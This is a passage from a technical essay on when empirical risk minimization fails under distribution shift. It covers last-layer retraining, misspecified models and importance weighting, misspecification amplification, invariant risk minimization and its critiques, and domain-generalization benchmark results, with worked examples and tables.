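All four points then have equal margins, so every later step has the same direction and the spurious weight stays at zero.

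### Have these networks still learned the core feature?

A network that relies on a shortcut may still compute the core feature in its inner layers but give it too little weight in the last layer. Researchers can test this by training the whole network with ERM, freezing everything except the last layer, and fitting a new last layer to held-out data. In the original method, deep feature reweighting, the held-out data contains the same number of examples from each group. If accuracy on the minority rises sharply, the frozen layers must already contain usable information about the core feature.

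Later studies reported gains even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested that retraining itself helped. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the two stages. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data. They argue that methods that seem to work without group labels balance the groups indirectly. One such method gives more weight to held-out examples that the first network got wrong, many of which belong to minority groups.

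The same experiment suggests that much of the failure is in the last layer. Retraining that layer on data with a given balance led to a worst-group accuracy very similar to that of a whole network trained with the same balance, most clearly on CivilComments. The inner layers learned from unbalanced data were thus nearly as useful as those learned from balanced data. But on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, ordinary ERM did better than every version of last-layer retraining in a comparison of ways to balance the classes.

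These networks had also been pretrained on large general datasets (ImageNet for images, books and Wikipedia for text). Their inner layers may have represented birds or toxic language before they saw any of the biased data. The results therefore show that ERM didn't erase the core features, but not that it would have learned them from the biased data alone.

The XOR simulations avoid this problem because the network starts from random weights. With a constant correlation, separate groups of neurons end up computing the signal and the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that last-layer retraining works by giving more weight to the neurons that compute the signal.

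Being able to read a feature from a network's activations is weaker evidence. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes networks trained to classify artificially colored pictures of clothing. A linear probe could read the color from the activations even when the colors were random and useless for the task. Information can evidently pass through a network without the network learning to use it. Last-layer retraining is a stricter test because the new layer has to classify new minority examples correctly, but it too can benefit from information that merely passed through.

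Retraining the last layer should help least when the correlation is extreme. Under the conditions of the XOR theorem, the signal weights stay small throughout the period analyzed, so a new last layer would have little signal to use.

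## What happens when the model cannot represent the true relation?

The proof that ERM survives a change in the inputs needs a model class that contains $m$, the function that gives the average label at each input. If the class is misspecified, ERM with unlimited data and squared loss instead finds the model in the class that minimizes

$$\int (f(x)-m(x))^2\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\,dx.$$

If the model class is misspecified, every model in it has errors at some inputs. Training minimizes the squared distance weighted by the density of training inputs, and this weighted total is smallest when the large errors fall where those inputs are rare. The best model therefore depends on $P(X)$, even if $P(Y\mid X)$ never changes. The training density doesn't matter for a well-specified class, because it contains a model with zero squared distance at every input.

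### A straight line through a curve

Let $Y=X^2$ exactly, let $X$ be normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and let the model be a straight line. The least-squares slope is the covariance of input and label divided by the variance of the input:

$$\text{slope}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,X^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}=\frac{2\mu v}{v}=2\mu,\qquad \text{intercept}=\mathbb{E}[X^2]-2\mu\cdot\mu=v-\mu^2.$$

This line is the tangent to the parabola at $\mu$, raised by $v$. Its error at input $x$ is $(x-\mu)^2-v$, so its mean squared error on the training distribution is $2v^2$. The table uses $v=1$ throughout and tests each line on inputs with mean 1.

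| Training mean | Best line | Error on the training distribution | Error at a test mean of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | $-2x$ | 2 | 34 |
| 0 | $1$ | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | $2x$ | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | $4x-3$ | 2 | 7 |

All four lines do equally well on new data from their own training distribution, so an ordinary validation set can't show which will fail. The labels follow the same rule in every row, the supports are identical and the data are unlimited, so only the capacity condition is false.

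In the dialogue, Irma uses the same parabola, with inputs that have mean zero and a variance $v$ that differs between environments. She says that the only invariant linear rule is $Y=0\cdot X$, even though $X$ causes $Y$ and determines it completely. This is true of lines through the origin. The best such line has slope $\mathbb{E}[X^3]/\mathbb{E}[X^2]=0$ in every environment, and its error is $3v^2$. A line with an intercept has a lower error, $2v^2$, but the best intercept is $v$, which changes with the environment. Requiring one rule to be optimal in every environment would therefore mean giving up the intercept and predicting zero for every input. For low-capacity problems, Eric advises weakening the demand for invariance and falling back on "good old ERM".

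### How a spurious feature fills the gap

Eric also suspects that a low-capacity model will use a spurious correlation if that is easier to capture. A second input makes this concrete. Let $X_1$ be standard normal, and let

$$Y=X_1^2,\qquad X_2=Y+\text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance 1. A model that can square $X_1$ predicts $Y$ perfectly and has no use for $X_2$. A linear model can't square anything, and $X_1$ has zero correlation with both $Y$ and $X_2$, so the best linear model gives $X_1$ no weight. The weight on $X_2$ is

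$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_2,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_2)}=\frac{2}{3},$$

because $Y$ has variance 2 and the noise adds 1. With an intercept of $\tfrac13$, the model's error is 0.67, compared with 2 for always guessing the average label.

Suppose $X_2=-Y+\text{noise}$ in the test environment. The label is still $X_1^2$, so $P(Y\mid X_1,X_2)$ hasn't changed. Every pair of inputs that can occur at test time could also occur in training.

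| Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Can square $X_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Best linear model | 0.67 | 7.8 |
| Always guesses 1 | 2 | 2 |

The linear model ignores the input that determines the label and relies entirely on $X_2$, which is only correlated with the label. If the two environments contributed equally to the training data, the correlation between $X_2$ and $Y$ would cancel, and the best linear model would be a constant guess. Varied data can therefore stop the model from relying on the spurious feature without enabling it to use the core one.

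The same thing can happen with cows and camels. Suppose the best shape classifier a small network can represent is wrong on 20% of pictures, whatever the background, while the background agrees with the label on 90%. When shape and background indicate different labels, the background is right more often (18% of all pictures, against 8%). ERM therefore relies on the background, and its error rate is 10% in training and 90% after the flip. If a larger network reduces the shape error to 5%, ERM relies on shape instead, and its error rate is 5% both in training and after the flip. The small network's shape errors have the same effect as label noise in Colored MNIST, except that more capacity can remove them.

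### Regularization as a limit on capacity

Regularization limits capacity, so even a huge network can be misspecified. Minimizing the loss with a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$, which Bombari and Mondelli analyze, gives the same answer as minimizing the loss alone among weights whose norm is at most some limit. If the true weights have a norm above this limit, the penalty excludes them from the class.

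In the earlier example with one core and one spurious feature, the label equals the core feature, so the true weights are 1 and 0. With a correlation of 0.9 and $\lambda=0.04$, the penalized fit has weights of about 0.85 and 0.13. This is the best fit among weights with a norm of at most 0.86, a limit that excludes the true rule because its norm is 1. If the correlation becomes −0.9, the fitted model's error rises about 17-fold, from 0.0045 in training to 0.078, while the true rule has no error at either correlation.

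More data doesn't fix this unless the penalty shrinks as the dataset grows. Arjovsky argues more generally that, even with infinite data, models trained with such a penalty average all the correlations they find, whether or not the conditional distribution is stable. Stopping gradient descent early can have a similar effect to the penalty, because the weights start near zero and need time to grow.

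### When the model is right, plain ERM is hard to beat

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* proves that, for a large family of well-specified models, minimizing the plain average training loss works better than importance weighting by the density ratio, even when the test inputs are known to differ from the training inputs. This is true although the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the test risk and the plain average is not.

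Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. It is ERM with the negative log-likelihood as the loss, which includes cross-entropy and, for normal noise, least squares. For a model with $d$ parameters and enough training examples, the theorem bounds the excess test risk, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, by

$$c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\left(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\right)\ln(d/\delta)}{n},$$

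where $c$ is a constant and Tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of the training (source) and test (target) distributions. Each records how sharply the expected loss curves around the true parameters. If it curves sharply in training, the data determine the parameters precisely, so $\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}$ describes how uncertain the estimates are. If it curves sharply at test time, a small mistake in the parameters is expensive, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures that expense.

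With a single slope and noise of variance 1, both matrices are ordinary numbers, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[x^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[x^2]$. The estimated slope has a variance of about $1/(n\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[x^2])$, and a slope error of $\Delta$ adds $\Delta^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[x^2]$ to the squared error at test time. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[x^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[x^2]}.$$

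The earlier pair of normal distributions, with standard deviations of 1 in training and 2 at test time, has an infinite density ratio, so the bound based on $C$ gave no guarantee. Here the ratio of test variance to training variance is 4, so the shift requires at most four times as much data. The bound based on $C$ also had to hold for models that concentrate their errors where test inputs are common. A line can't do this, because a small error in its slope produces a prediction error that grows only in proportion to $x$.

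If the training inputs are standard normal in $d$ dimensions and the test inputs have mean $\alpha$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction, the trace is $\|\alpha\|^2+\sigma^2d$. When $d=100$ and $\sigma^2=1$, moving the test mean a distance of 10 from the training mean raises the trace from 100 to 200, so the same accuracy takes twice as much data.

The matching lower bound applies to every algorithm, including any designed for that particular pair of input distributions. For large enough $n$, no algorithm can guarantee an expected excess risk below $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})/(50n)$ for all true parameters in a given region. ERM is therefore optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors.

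The paper may be right that this setting is increasingly relevant because large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well-specified, but its theorems don't cover those models. They assume an invertible information matrix and, in the main version, a training loss with a single minimum, which a network doesn't have if it fits its data in many different ways. The theorems can also require a very large number of examples. For logistic regression, the paper's threshold grows at least as fast as $d^4$, although it notes that this may be more than necessary. For one class of nonparametric models, the paper cites a proof that ERM is suboptimal under covariate shift.

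### When the model is wrong, weighting matters

The same paper gives an example in which plain ERM gets the sign of the slope wrong. The label is $X^2$ plus noise, and the model is a line through the origin. The inputs have variance 1 and a mean of −10 in training and 10 at test time. The best slope is about −10.2 for the training distribution and +10.2 for the test distribution. At $x=10$, ERM predicts −102, but the correct value is 100. If the true relation had been a line through the origin, the same shift would not have increased ERM's expected error, because $\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ is 101 in both training and test.

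Importance weighting converges to the right slope in this example, but not with any realistic amount of data. The density ratio is $e^{20x}$, and a training input near 10 would be 20 standard deviations from the training mean. Among 10,000 training inputs, the largest is typically about −6.1. It receives nearly all the weight, so the weighted slope is also about −6.1, which still has the wrong sign.

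A milder shift is a favorable case for weighting. Suppose the training inputs have mean 0 and variance 4, and the test inputs have mean 1 and variance 1. The ratio of test density to training density then never exceeds 2.4. We fit a line with an intercept, first to a parabola and then to a linear relation, with noise of variance 1.

| True relation | Quantity | Plain ERM | Weighted ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
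| $Y=X^2$ | Test error with unlimited data | 10 | 2 |
| A line plus noise | Excess test error with 1,000 examples | 0.0015 | 0.0028 |

When the true relation is the parabola, the unweighted fit is the flat line $Y=4$, and the weighted fit is $Y=2X$, the best line for the test inputs. When the true relation is a line, both methods converge to it, but weighting needs about 85% more data for the same accuracy because it gives less weight to informative examples far from the test inputs. If the true relation is a line plus $cX^2$, the two methods perform equally well at roughly $c=0.4/\sqrt n$, which is 0.04 with 100 examples and 0.004 with 10,000, so a slightly wrong model can safely be fit without weighting on a small sample but not on a large one.

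The general guarantee for weighted likelihood has the same form as the one for plain likelihood, but its matrices include the weights. It requires a bounded density ratio, and when the model can represent the true relation, its constant is at least as large as that of plain likelihood. The proof that weighting can also be optimal covers only a specially constructed case, in which the training inputs fill a ball and the test inputs fill a smaller ball inside it. One linear rule holds in the inner ball, and a different one may hold outside it. Training examples outside the inner ball therefore give no information about the rule for the test inputs, and weighting discards them.

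In practice, one usually has to estimate the density ratio from data. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that standard weighting can be unstable in finite samples. The best degree of correction depends on the severity of the shift, the tails of the density ratio, how accurately one can estimate the ratio, noise and misspecification. A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power and choose the exponent with a data-driven criterion. The paper argues that using a single exponent ignores uncertainty about how much to correct.

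Weighting also doesn't make a model use the core feature. In the example with $X_1^2$, weighting toward the test environment would change the coefficient on $X_2$ from $\tfrac23$ to $-\tfrac23$. The test error would fall from 7.8 to 0.67, but the linear model would still not use $X_1$ and would fail if the relation between $X_2$ and the target reversed again.

### Flexible models can be misspecified too

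*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) extends this analysis to kernel ridge regression. This method predicts from a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training inputs, and is fitted with a penalty on complicated functions. The similarity measure, called the kernel, determines the model class, which can be as small as the linear functions or large enough to approximate almost any function.

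As data accumulates and the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate, unweighted regression converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, and weighted regression converges to the best one for the test inputs. If the class contains the true function, both approximations equal it. Otherwise, the distance between the two approximations remains in the error bound however large $n$ becomes. Classes with this problem include polynomials of fixed degree and functions that add separate effects of each input, and kernels that correspond to finite-width neural networks can have it too.

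Their simulations use a smooth curve and a nearly step-shaped one, with training inputs centered at 0 and test inputs centered at 1.5. With a flexible Gaussian kernel and the best penalty for each method, unweighted regression was slightly better on the smooth curve, but weighting was better on the steps. A Gaussian kernel can approximate even the steps as closely as desired, so the gain from weighting must come from limited data and the penalty. Evidently, a model class can be flexible enough in principle and still behave as if it were misspecified. With a straight-line model, weighting was clearly better on the smooth curve.

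Gogolashvili and colleagues also study clipping, which caps the weights at a threshold. Clipping introduces some bias but stops a few examples from dominating the fit. If the threshold increases with the sample size at the right rate, the error falls almost as fast as it would without a shift, even for some unbounded density ratios.

### Errors that the shift multiplies

No straight line is close to the parabola everywhere, but Amortila and colleagues show that ERM can do badly even when the class contains a model that is nearly right at every input.

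Suppose the true average label is 0 for every input and the model class contains two models. The first predicts 0.1 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.01 on any distribution. The second predicts 0 for 96% of training inputs and 0.499 for the other 4%. Its training error is $0.04\times0.249=0.00996$, just below 0.01, so ERM with unlimited data selects it. If all the test inputs come from that 4%, the test-to-training density ratio there is 25 and the selected model's error rises to 0.249, while the first model's error would still be 0.01.

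Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. If some model is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth at every input, the test error of ERM is at most of the order

$$C\varepsilon^2+C\,\frac{\ln(|\mathcal H|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The second term is the estimation error, which disappears with more data. The first term remains, and the example shows that ERM's actual error can include it.

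Weighting would prevent this but requires knowledge of the test inputs. Disagreement-based regression prevents it without that knowledge. It compares every pair of models, counting only the inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold, and selects the model that does best in its worst comparison. In the example, with a threshold of 0.3, only the rare 4% of inputs count, and the first model is clearly better on them. In general, the method keeps the first term below $17\varepsilon^2$ whatever the value of $C$. It doesn't appear to be computationally tractable, so for now it mainly proves that the amplification comes from ERM, not from the problem itself. The result also depends on the class containing a model that is good everywhere. If the class only contains one that is good on average over the training inputs, no method that must choose from the class can avoid amplification.

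This problem is common in reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns to choose actions that earn reward. An offline algorithm learns from a fixed log of past decisions, often by using regression to predict future reward. The policy it learns then leads to situations that were less common in the log. For one standard algorithm, the known bound on lost reward contains a misspecification term proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ limits the ratio of how often any candidate policy reaches a given combination of situation and action to how often that combination appears in the log. Amortila and colleagues replace ordinary regression with their own method and reduce the term to $\varepsilon$, which removes a factor of five when $C=25$. They obtain a similar result for algorithms that collect their own data. Earlier lower bounds show that under a weaker assumption about coverage,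 no algorithm can avoid amplifying the misspecification error.

### The price of more capacity

The direct remedy is a larger model class, but it needs more data, and a shift in the inputs can greatly increase the amount needed. Suppose again that $Y=X^2$ plus noise of variance 1, and that the inputs have variance 1 in both training and testing. The table gives the approximate squared distance between the model's predictions and the true average label when the mean of the inputs shifts by 1 or by 20.

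| Model | Mean moves by 1, 100 examples | Mean moves by 20, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 7 | 161,600 |
| Parabola | 0.07 | 8 |
| Cubic | 0.12 | 1,100 |

The line's error comes almost entirely from misspecification, so more data would hardly reduce it. The other two classes contain the true relation, and their errors are the trace from the likelihood theorem divided by $n$. The unnecessary cubic term does little harm under the small shift. Under the large one, it multiplies the error by about 135, because the training data leave a slight uncertainty about the cubic coefficient, which has an enormous effect on predictions 20 standard deviations away. Even then, the cubic's error is far smaller than the line's.

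With overparameterized networks, the second danger can outweigh the first. In the experiments with upweighting, for example, networks did worse on minority groups as they grew. Gogolashvili and colleagues also describe experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which the effect of weighting on a deep network faded once the network had separated the classes. A large network therefore does not need weighting if it is well-specified and has enough data. With too little data, it may still need a correction that weighting can no longer provide.

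Training error helps distinguish limited capacity from limited data. A model that lacks capacity makes mistakes on the minority examples it was trained on, and adding more such examples doesn't eliminate those mistakes, whereas a model that lacks data can fit its training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. By this test, the ResNet-50 that misclassified about half of its training pictures of landbirds on water looks more like it had limited capacity. But deep networks easily fit even random labels, so the limit probably came from regularization or the training procedure rather than the architecture.

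## Where ERM fails, do other objectives or larger scale do better?

The argument from the dialogue leads to testable predictions. When its conditions on labels, coverage, data and capacity all hold, no other objective can improve on ERM. If $P(Y\mid X)$ changes between environments, an objective based on what the environments have in common might do better. Larger scale should help mainly where coverage, data or capacity was the problem.

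### How invariant risk minimization works

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues, splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It allows only representations for which a single classifier is the best possible in every training environment, and picks the one with the lowest total risk:

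$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

For squared loss and cross-entropy, the condition means that the average label for given features is the same in every environment where those features occur. In the two training countries of the first cow and camel example, 17% and 9% of sandy pictures show a cow, so a representation that keeps only the background violates the condition. Keeping only the shape satisfies it, and so does keeping the full picture, because a given picture has the same label everywhere. IRM therefore doesn't need to discard anything, and its solution is the same as ERM's.

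The constraint is hard to optimize because it contains a separate minimization for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\Phi$ output the prediction itself and multiplies it by a dummy number $w$, fixed at 1. If a small change in $w$ would lower the loss in some environment, the prediction isn't optimal there. IRMv1 therefore penalizes the derivative:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

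With $\lambda=0$ this is ERM, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on invariance.

On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 66.9% in the test environment, while ERM scored 17.1%. IRM's score was not far below the 73.0% of a network trained on grayscale images. But IRM was less accurate than ERM in the training environments, at 70.8% compared with 87.4%.

Two training environments aren't always enough, though. Take the earlier linear example, in which $X_2=\beta Y+\text{noise}$, with $\beta=10$ in one training environment and $\beta=20$ in the other. The rule that predicts $X_1$ satisfies IRM's condition and has an error of 1 in both. So does

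$$\hat Y=-0.80\,X_1+0.06\,X_2,$$

which has an error of 1.60 in the first environment and 0.40 in the second, for the same average of 1. All the variables are normal, so the average label given this prediction equals the prediction in both environments. Even the full version of IRM therefore has no reason to prefer $X_1$, although the second rule's error at $\beta=-200$ is about 358. A third environment with another value of $\beta$ would settle the matter. The condition is a quadratic equation in $\beta$, which has at most two solutions unless the weight on $X_2$ is zero.

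Arjovsky and colleagues' main example needs only two environments, but their general theorem for linear problems requires roughly $d-r+d/r$ environments for $d$ inputs and a representation with $r$ independent features. They call this number pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

They also considered minimizing the error in the worst training environment. They prove that, under technical conditions, this amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the training risks. In the linear example, using $X_2$ lowers a model's training risk for every mix of $\beta=10$ and $\beta=20$, so changing the weights doesn't help.

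### Four versions of Colored MNIST

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares how many examples the two methods need. Under covariate shift, with a finite, well-specified class, ERM comes within $\nu$ of the lowest risk once the number of examples exceeds

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta},$$

where $L$ is a bound on the loss. IRM's requirement has a 4 in place of the 2, which adds about 4% for a million models and $\delta=0.05$. IRM also needs enough data to estimate its penalty, but this second requirement doesn't grow with the size of the class. For large classes, the two methods therefore need about the same amount of data.

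If a hidden confounder influences both the label and a spurious feature, or if the label causes that feature, ERM keeps using the spurious feature even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial relations, invariant risk minimization (IRM) gets close to the rule that uses only the core features, given enough varied environments. With $n$ inputs and a polynomial of degree $p$, the number of environments has to grow in proportion to $n^p$, so ten inputs and a cubic relation would require roughly a thousand environments.

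The paper proves that this rule has the lowest worst-case risk. The proof assumes that, given the core features, the label is equally noisy in every environment, and that in at least one possible environment the other features add no information. No predictor can beat the core rule in that environment, and the core rule has the same risk in all the others. The result does not cover average risk across environments.

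The paper then tests these predictions on four versions of Colored MNIST, all with two training environments and a test environment in which the color's relation to the label or to the label noise reverses:

- **Covariate shift.** The labels have no noise. The spurious correlation comes from selection, since the training sets keep mostly images whose color matches the digit's class.
- **Anticausal.** This is the original design, in which the color depends on a noisy label.
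- **Confounded.** The color depends on whether the label was flipped. Color alone then contains no information about the label, but color and shape together do.
- **Hybrid.** The color follows the anticausal rule with probability 0.8 and the confounded rule otherwise.

The table shows error rates in the test environment.

| Version | ERM, 1,000 examples | IRM, 1,000 examples | ERM, 60,000 examples | IRM, 60,000 examples |
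|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 47.3% | 42.8% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| Anticausal | 78.0% | 77.1% | 72.0% | 32.8% |
| Confounded | 65.2% | 65.6% | 67.6% | 44.9% |
| Hybrid | 65.4% | 67.0% | 59.7% | 32.8% |

The results with 60,000 examples match the prediction. ERM is slightly better under covariate shift, and IRM is much better in the other three versions. But IRM's error rate in the confounded version is still 44.9%, which is only a little better than guessing, while the shape rule's would be 25%.

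The results with 1,000 examples cast doubt on Eric's suggestion in the original dialogue that searching for invariance could sometimes make up for a lack of data. Under covariate shift, only about 150 of the 1,000 images have a color that disagrees with the digit's class, and both methods do badly. With 5,000 examples, ERM has the lower error rate, 23.9% compared with 28.9%.

The setup favored IRM in one way. The researchers chose the penalty $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, but allowed only values of 10,000 or more. If they had allowed values near zero, they could have ended up with something close to ERM, because color improves accuracy in the training environments.

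In a regression experiment with ten inputs and a confounder, IRM's advantage over ERM disappeared as the number of examples grew. With 50 examples, the squared distance from the ideal weights was 1.48 for ERM and 0.59 for IRM. With 2,000, it was 0.07 for both, because ERM's bias was very small in this problem. Another objective can therefore help when $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, but the gain may be negligible.

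### Objections to IRM

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) shows that IRMv1 can fail where full IRM succeeds. Its example reduces Colored MNIST to a shape bit and a color bit, with a label of $+1$ or $-1$. The shape bit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The color bit disagrees with the label 20% or 25% of the time in training and 90% of the time at test time.

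By symmetry, a predictor here needs only two numbers: its output $p$ when both bits are $+1$, and its output $q$ when shape is $+1$ and color is $-1$. The best rule based on shape alone has $p=q=0.8$. In an environment where the color is wrong with probability $c$, the derivative in IRMv1 is zero if

$$(0.9-0.8c)\,p^2+(0.1+0.8c)\,q^2=(0.9-c)\,p+(c-0.1)\,q.$$

Both sides are linear in $c$, so a pair that satisfies the equation for two values of $c$ satisfies it for all of them. One such pair is $p\approx0.96$ and $q\approx0.29$, which uses the color. It has a lower training loss than the shape rule, so the practical method selects it, even with infinitely many training environments.

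Full IRM rejects this pair because it requires the average label to match the prediction at each output separately. The derivative condition only requires predictions that are too high at one output to balance predictions that are too low at another. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) makes the same point in general terms and calls this a fundamental flaw, because the balance depends on how often each output occurs in an environment.

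In the test environment, the loss (half the mean squared error) is 0.18 for full IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the practical version of IRM. But all three predict the label that the shape indicates, so they have the same error rate and differ only in confidence. With the error rates of the original Colored MNIST, the equations have no extra solution of this kind, and the practical version learns the shape rule.

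Kamath and colleagues add that IRM is fragile when data are limited. A rule that is invariant across the true distributions usually looks slightly different in each finite sample, so requiring strict invariance can rule it out.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) raise a more basic problem in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They study classification with unlimited data from each environment, where the inputs are a linear mixture of features and $d_e$ of the feature dimensions have a relation to the label that varies across environments. IRM finds the right predictor when there are more than $d_e$ environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, it relies on the varying features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training risk than the right one. For photographs, $d_e$ is probably far larger than the number of environments anyone has collected.

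When the inputs are a nonlinear function of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the ideal one on the training distribution and like ERM almost everywhere else. It nearly minimizes IRM's objective because inputs far from the training data have almost no effect on the training loss or the penalty. If the correlations reverse in a distant test environment, its accuracy is close to zero. IRM therefore depends on the training data covering the test inputs, much as ERM does. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training a network would find it.

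Despite these objections, IRM might still work when the model is simple and a few shortcuts vary visibly between environments. A recent study of text classification tested roughly this situation.

### Text with planted shortcuts

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on features from DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model whose weights they kept fixed. The classifiers predicted whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, what topic a news article covered, and whether a film was a thriller or a romance.

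They created a shortcut in three ways. In the first, they inserted words that depended on a noisy label. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted words. In the third, they selected examples so that a feature of the text usually agreed with the label. The shortcut's strength differed between two training environments, and its direction reversed in the test environment. The table gives test accuracy for ERM, then IRM.

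| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label determines inserted words | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection of examples | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM was more accurate than ERM in the reversed environment in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On new data from the training environments it was less accurate in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. These results imply that if the test data mixed examples from the training and reversed environments, IRM would be more accurate once the share of reversed examples passed a threshold, which ranges from 4% to 36% across the nine cases.

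IRM had an advantage in the last row but not on the covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST, which seems to contradict the argument because selection produced both shifts. The difference is probably that the digit's shape determined its label in that version of Colored MNIST, while a review's text doesn't determine whether readers found it helpful. Selection changes $P(Y\mid X)$ only when the label is uncertain given the input. Suppose a text has label A with probability 70% before selection, and its shortcut points to B. If selection is nine times as likely to keep an example when its shortcut and label agree, the odds of A fall from $70:30$ to $70:270$, a probability of about 21%. If the text has label A with certainty, selection can't change its label. News topics are the least uncertain of the row's three labels, and IRM's gain was smallest for them.

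Each experiment has one planted shortcut and only 768 features per text, which may be why two environments were enough despite the theorems of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Grunenwald and colleagues also found that IRM's test accuracy tended to rise as the two training environments became more different. When the environments are identical, IRM cannot detect that the shortcut is unstable.

IRM has done less well with natural environments. Grunenwald and colleagues describe earlier work by Dranker, He and Belinkov, who tested it on judging whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, and helped more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

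### The benchmark record

Domain generalization is the task of training on several environments and predicting in a new one, without any data from it. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had both co-written the original IRM paper, published DomainBed, which tested many methods for this task under the same conditions. Dong and colleagues, whose benchmark follows DomainBed's protocol for choosing models, summarize DomainBed as finding that carefully tuned ERM can match or outperform many specialized methods.

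Two large studies from 2026 extend the comparison to other kinds of data. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) trained models to recognize activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. One series of tests used a different dataset as the new environment, and the other used a different position on the body, such as the shin instead of the waist. They did 410,400 training runs with four networks and thirteen objectives, and chose settings using only data from the training environments.

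No other objective significantly outperformed ERM in either series. The best alternative across datasets, ERM++, was 0.8 points better than ERM. It still minimizes the ordinary loss but changes the training procedure, for example by averaging the weights from different stages of training. The study doesn't include IRM, but it includes a related method, VREx, which penalizes differences in risk between environments. Averaged over all the settings the researchers tried, VREx was 7.0 points worse than ERM across datasets and 1.0 point worse across positions.

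Combining several changes helped more. ERM++ with a network that adapts its filters to each input raised accuracy across datasets by 2.9 points, to 70.5%. Across positions, the same combination plus an extra pretraining step raised accuracy by 4.9 points, to 52.5%. These gains are somewhat overstated because they come from the best of 260 combinations, ranked by accuracy in the new environments.

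In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ERM with eight specialized methods for data that combine several sources, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets and also selected models using only the training environments. The table shows average accuracy when the networks use all available kinds of input.

| Task | ERM | Best specialized method | Trained on the test environment |
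|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Motor faults under four operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in video clips | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the improvements over ERM marginal, which is true of the sentiment task, but the gain of 8.3 points on motor faults is substantial. Their stronger finding is that no method is consistently best. Three different methods produced the four best results, and the best method on kitchen videos without sound came last on motor faults, below ERM. Someone choosing a method in advance couldn't count on the gains in the table.

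Such gains are consistent with the argument. A motor running under new conditions may produce vibrations unlike any in the training data, and a method with suitable assumptions can then beat ERM even if the labeling rule hasn't changed.

Some researchers do claim a consistent improvement. In *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026) consider environments that differ both in how common each class is and in how its members look. Their method, RC-Align, makes the features of same-class examples from different environments more similar. It achieves state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks and on benchmarks with rare classes.

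Their theoretical case against ERM is weaker. They bound the risk in a new environment by the training risk plus terms for the change in class frequencies and the change in features, and point out that ERM minimizes only the training risk. But the version of the bound that justifies their training loss also contains the constant $L_\ell R$, where $R$ is the diameter of the feature space and $L_\ell$ limits how fast the loss can change with the features. This constant is at least as large as any difference in loss between two examples of the same class. The bound therefore stays loose even if the features match perfectly, so it can't explain why the method works.

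### Could these benchmarks reveal a difference?

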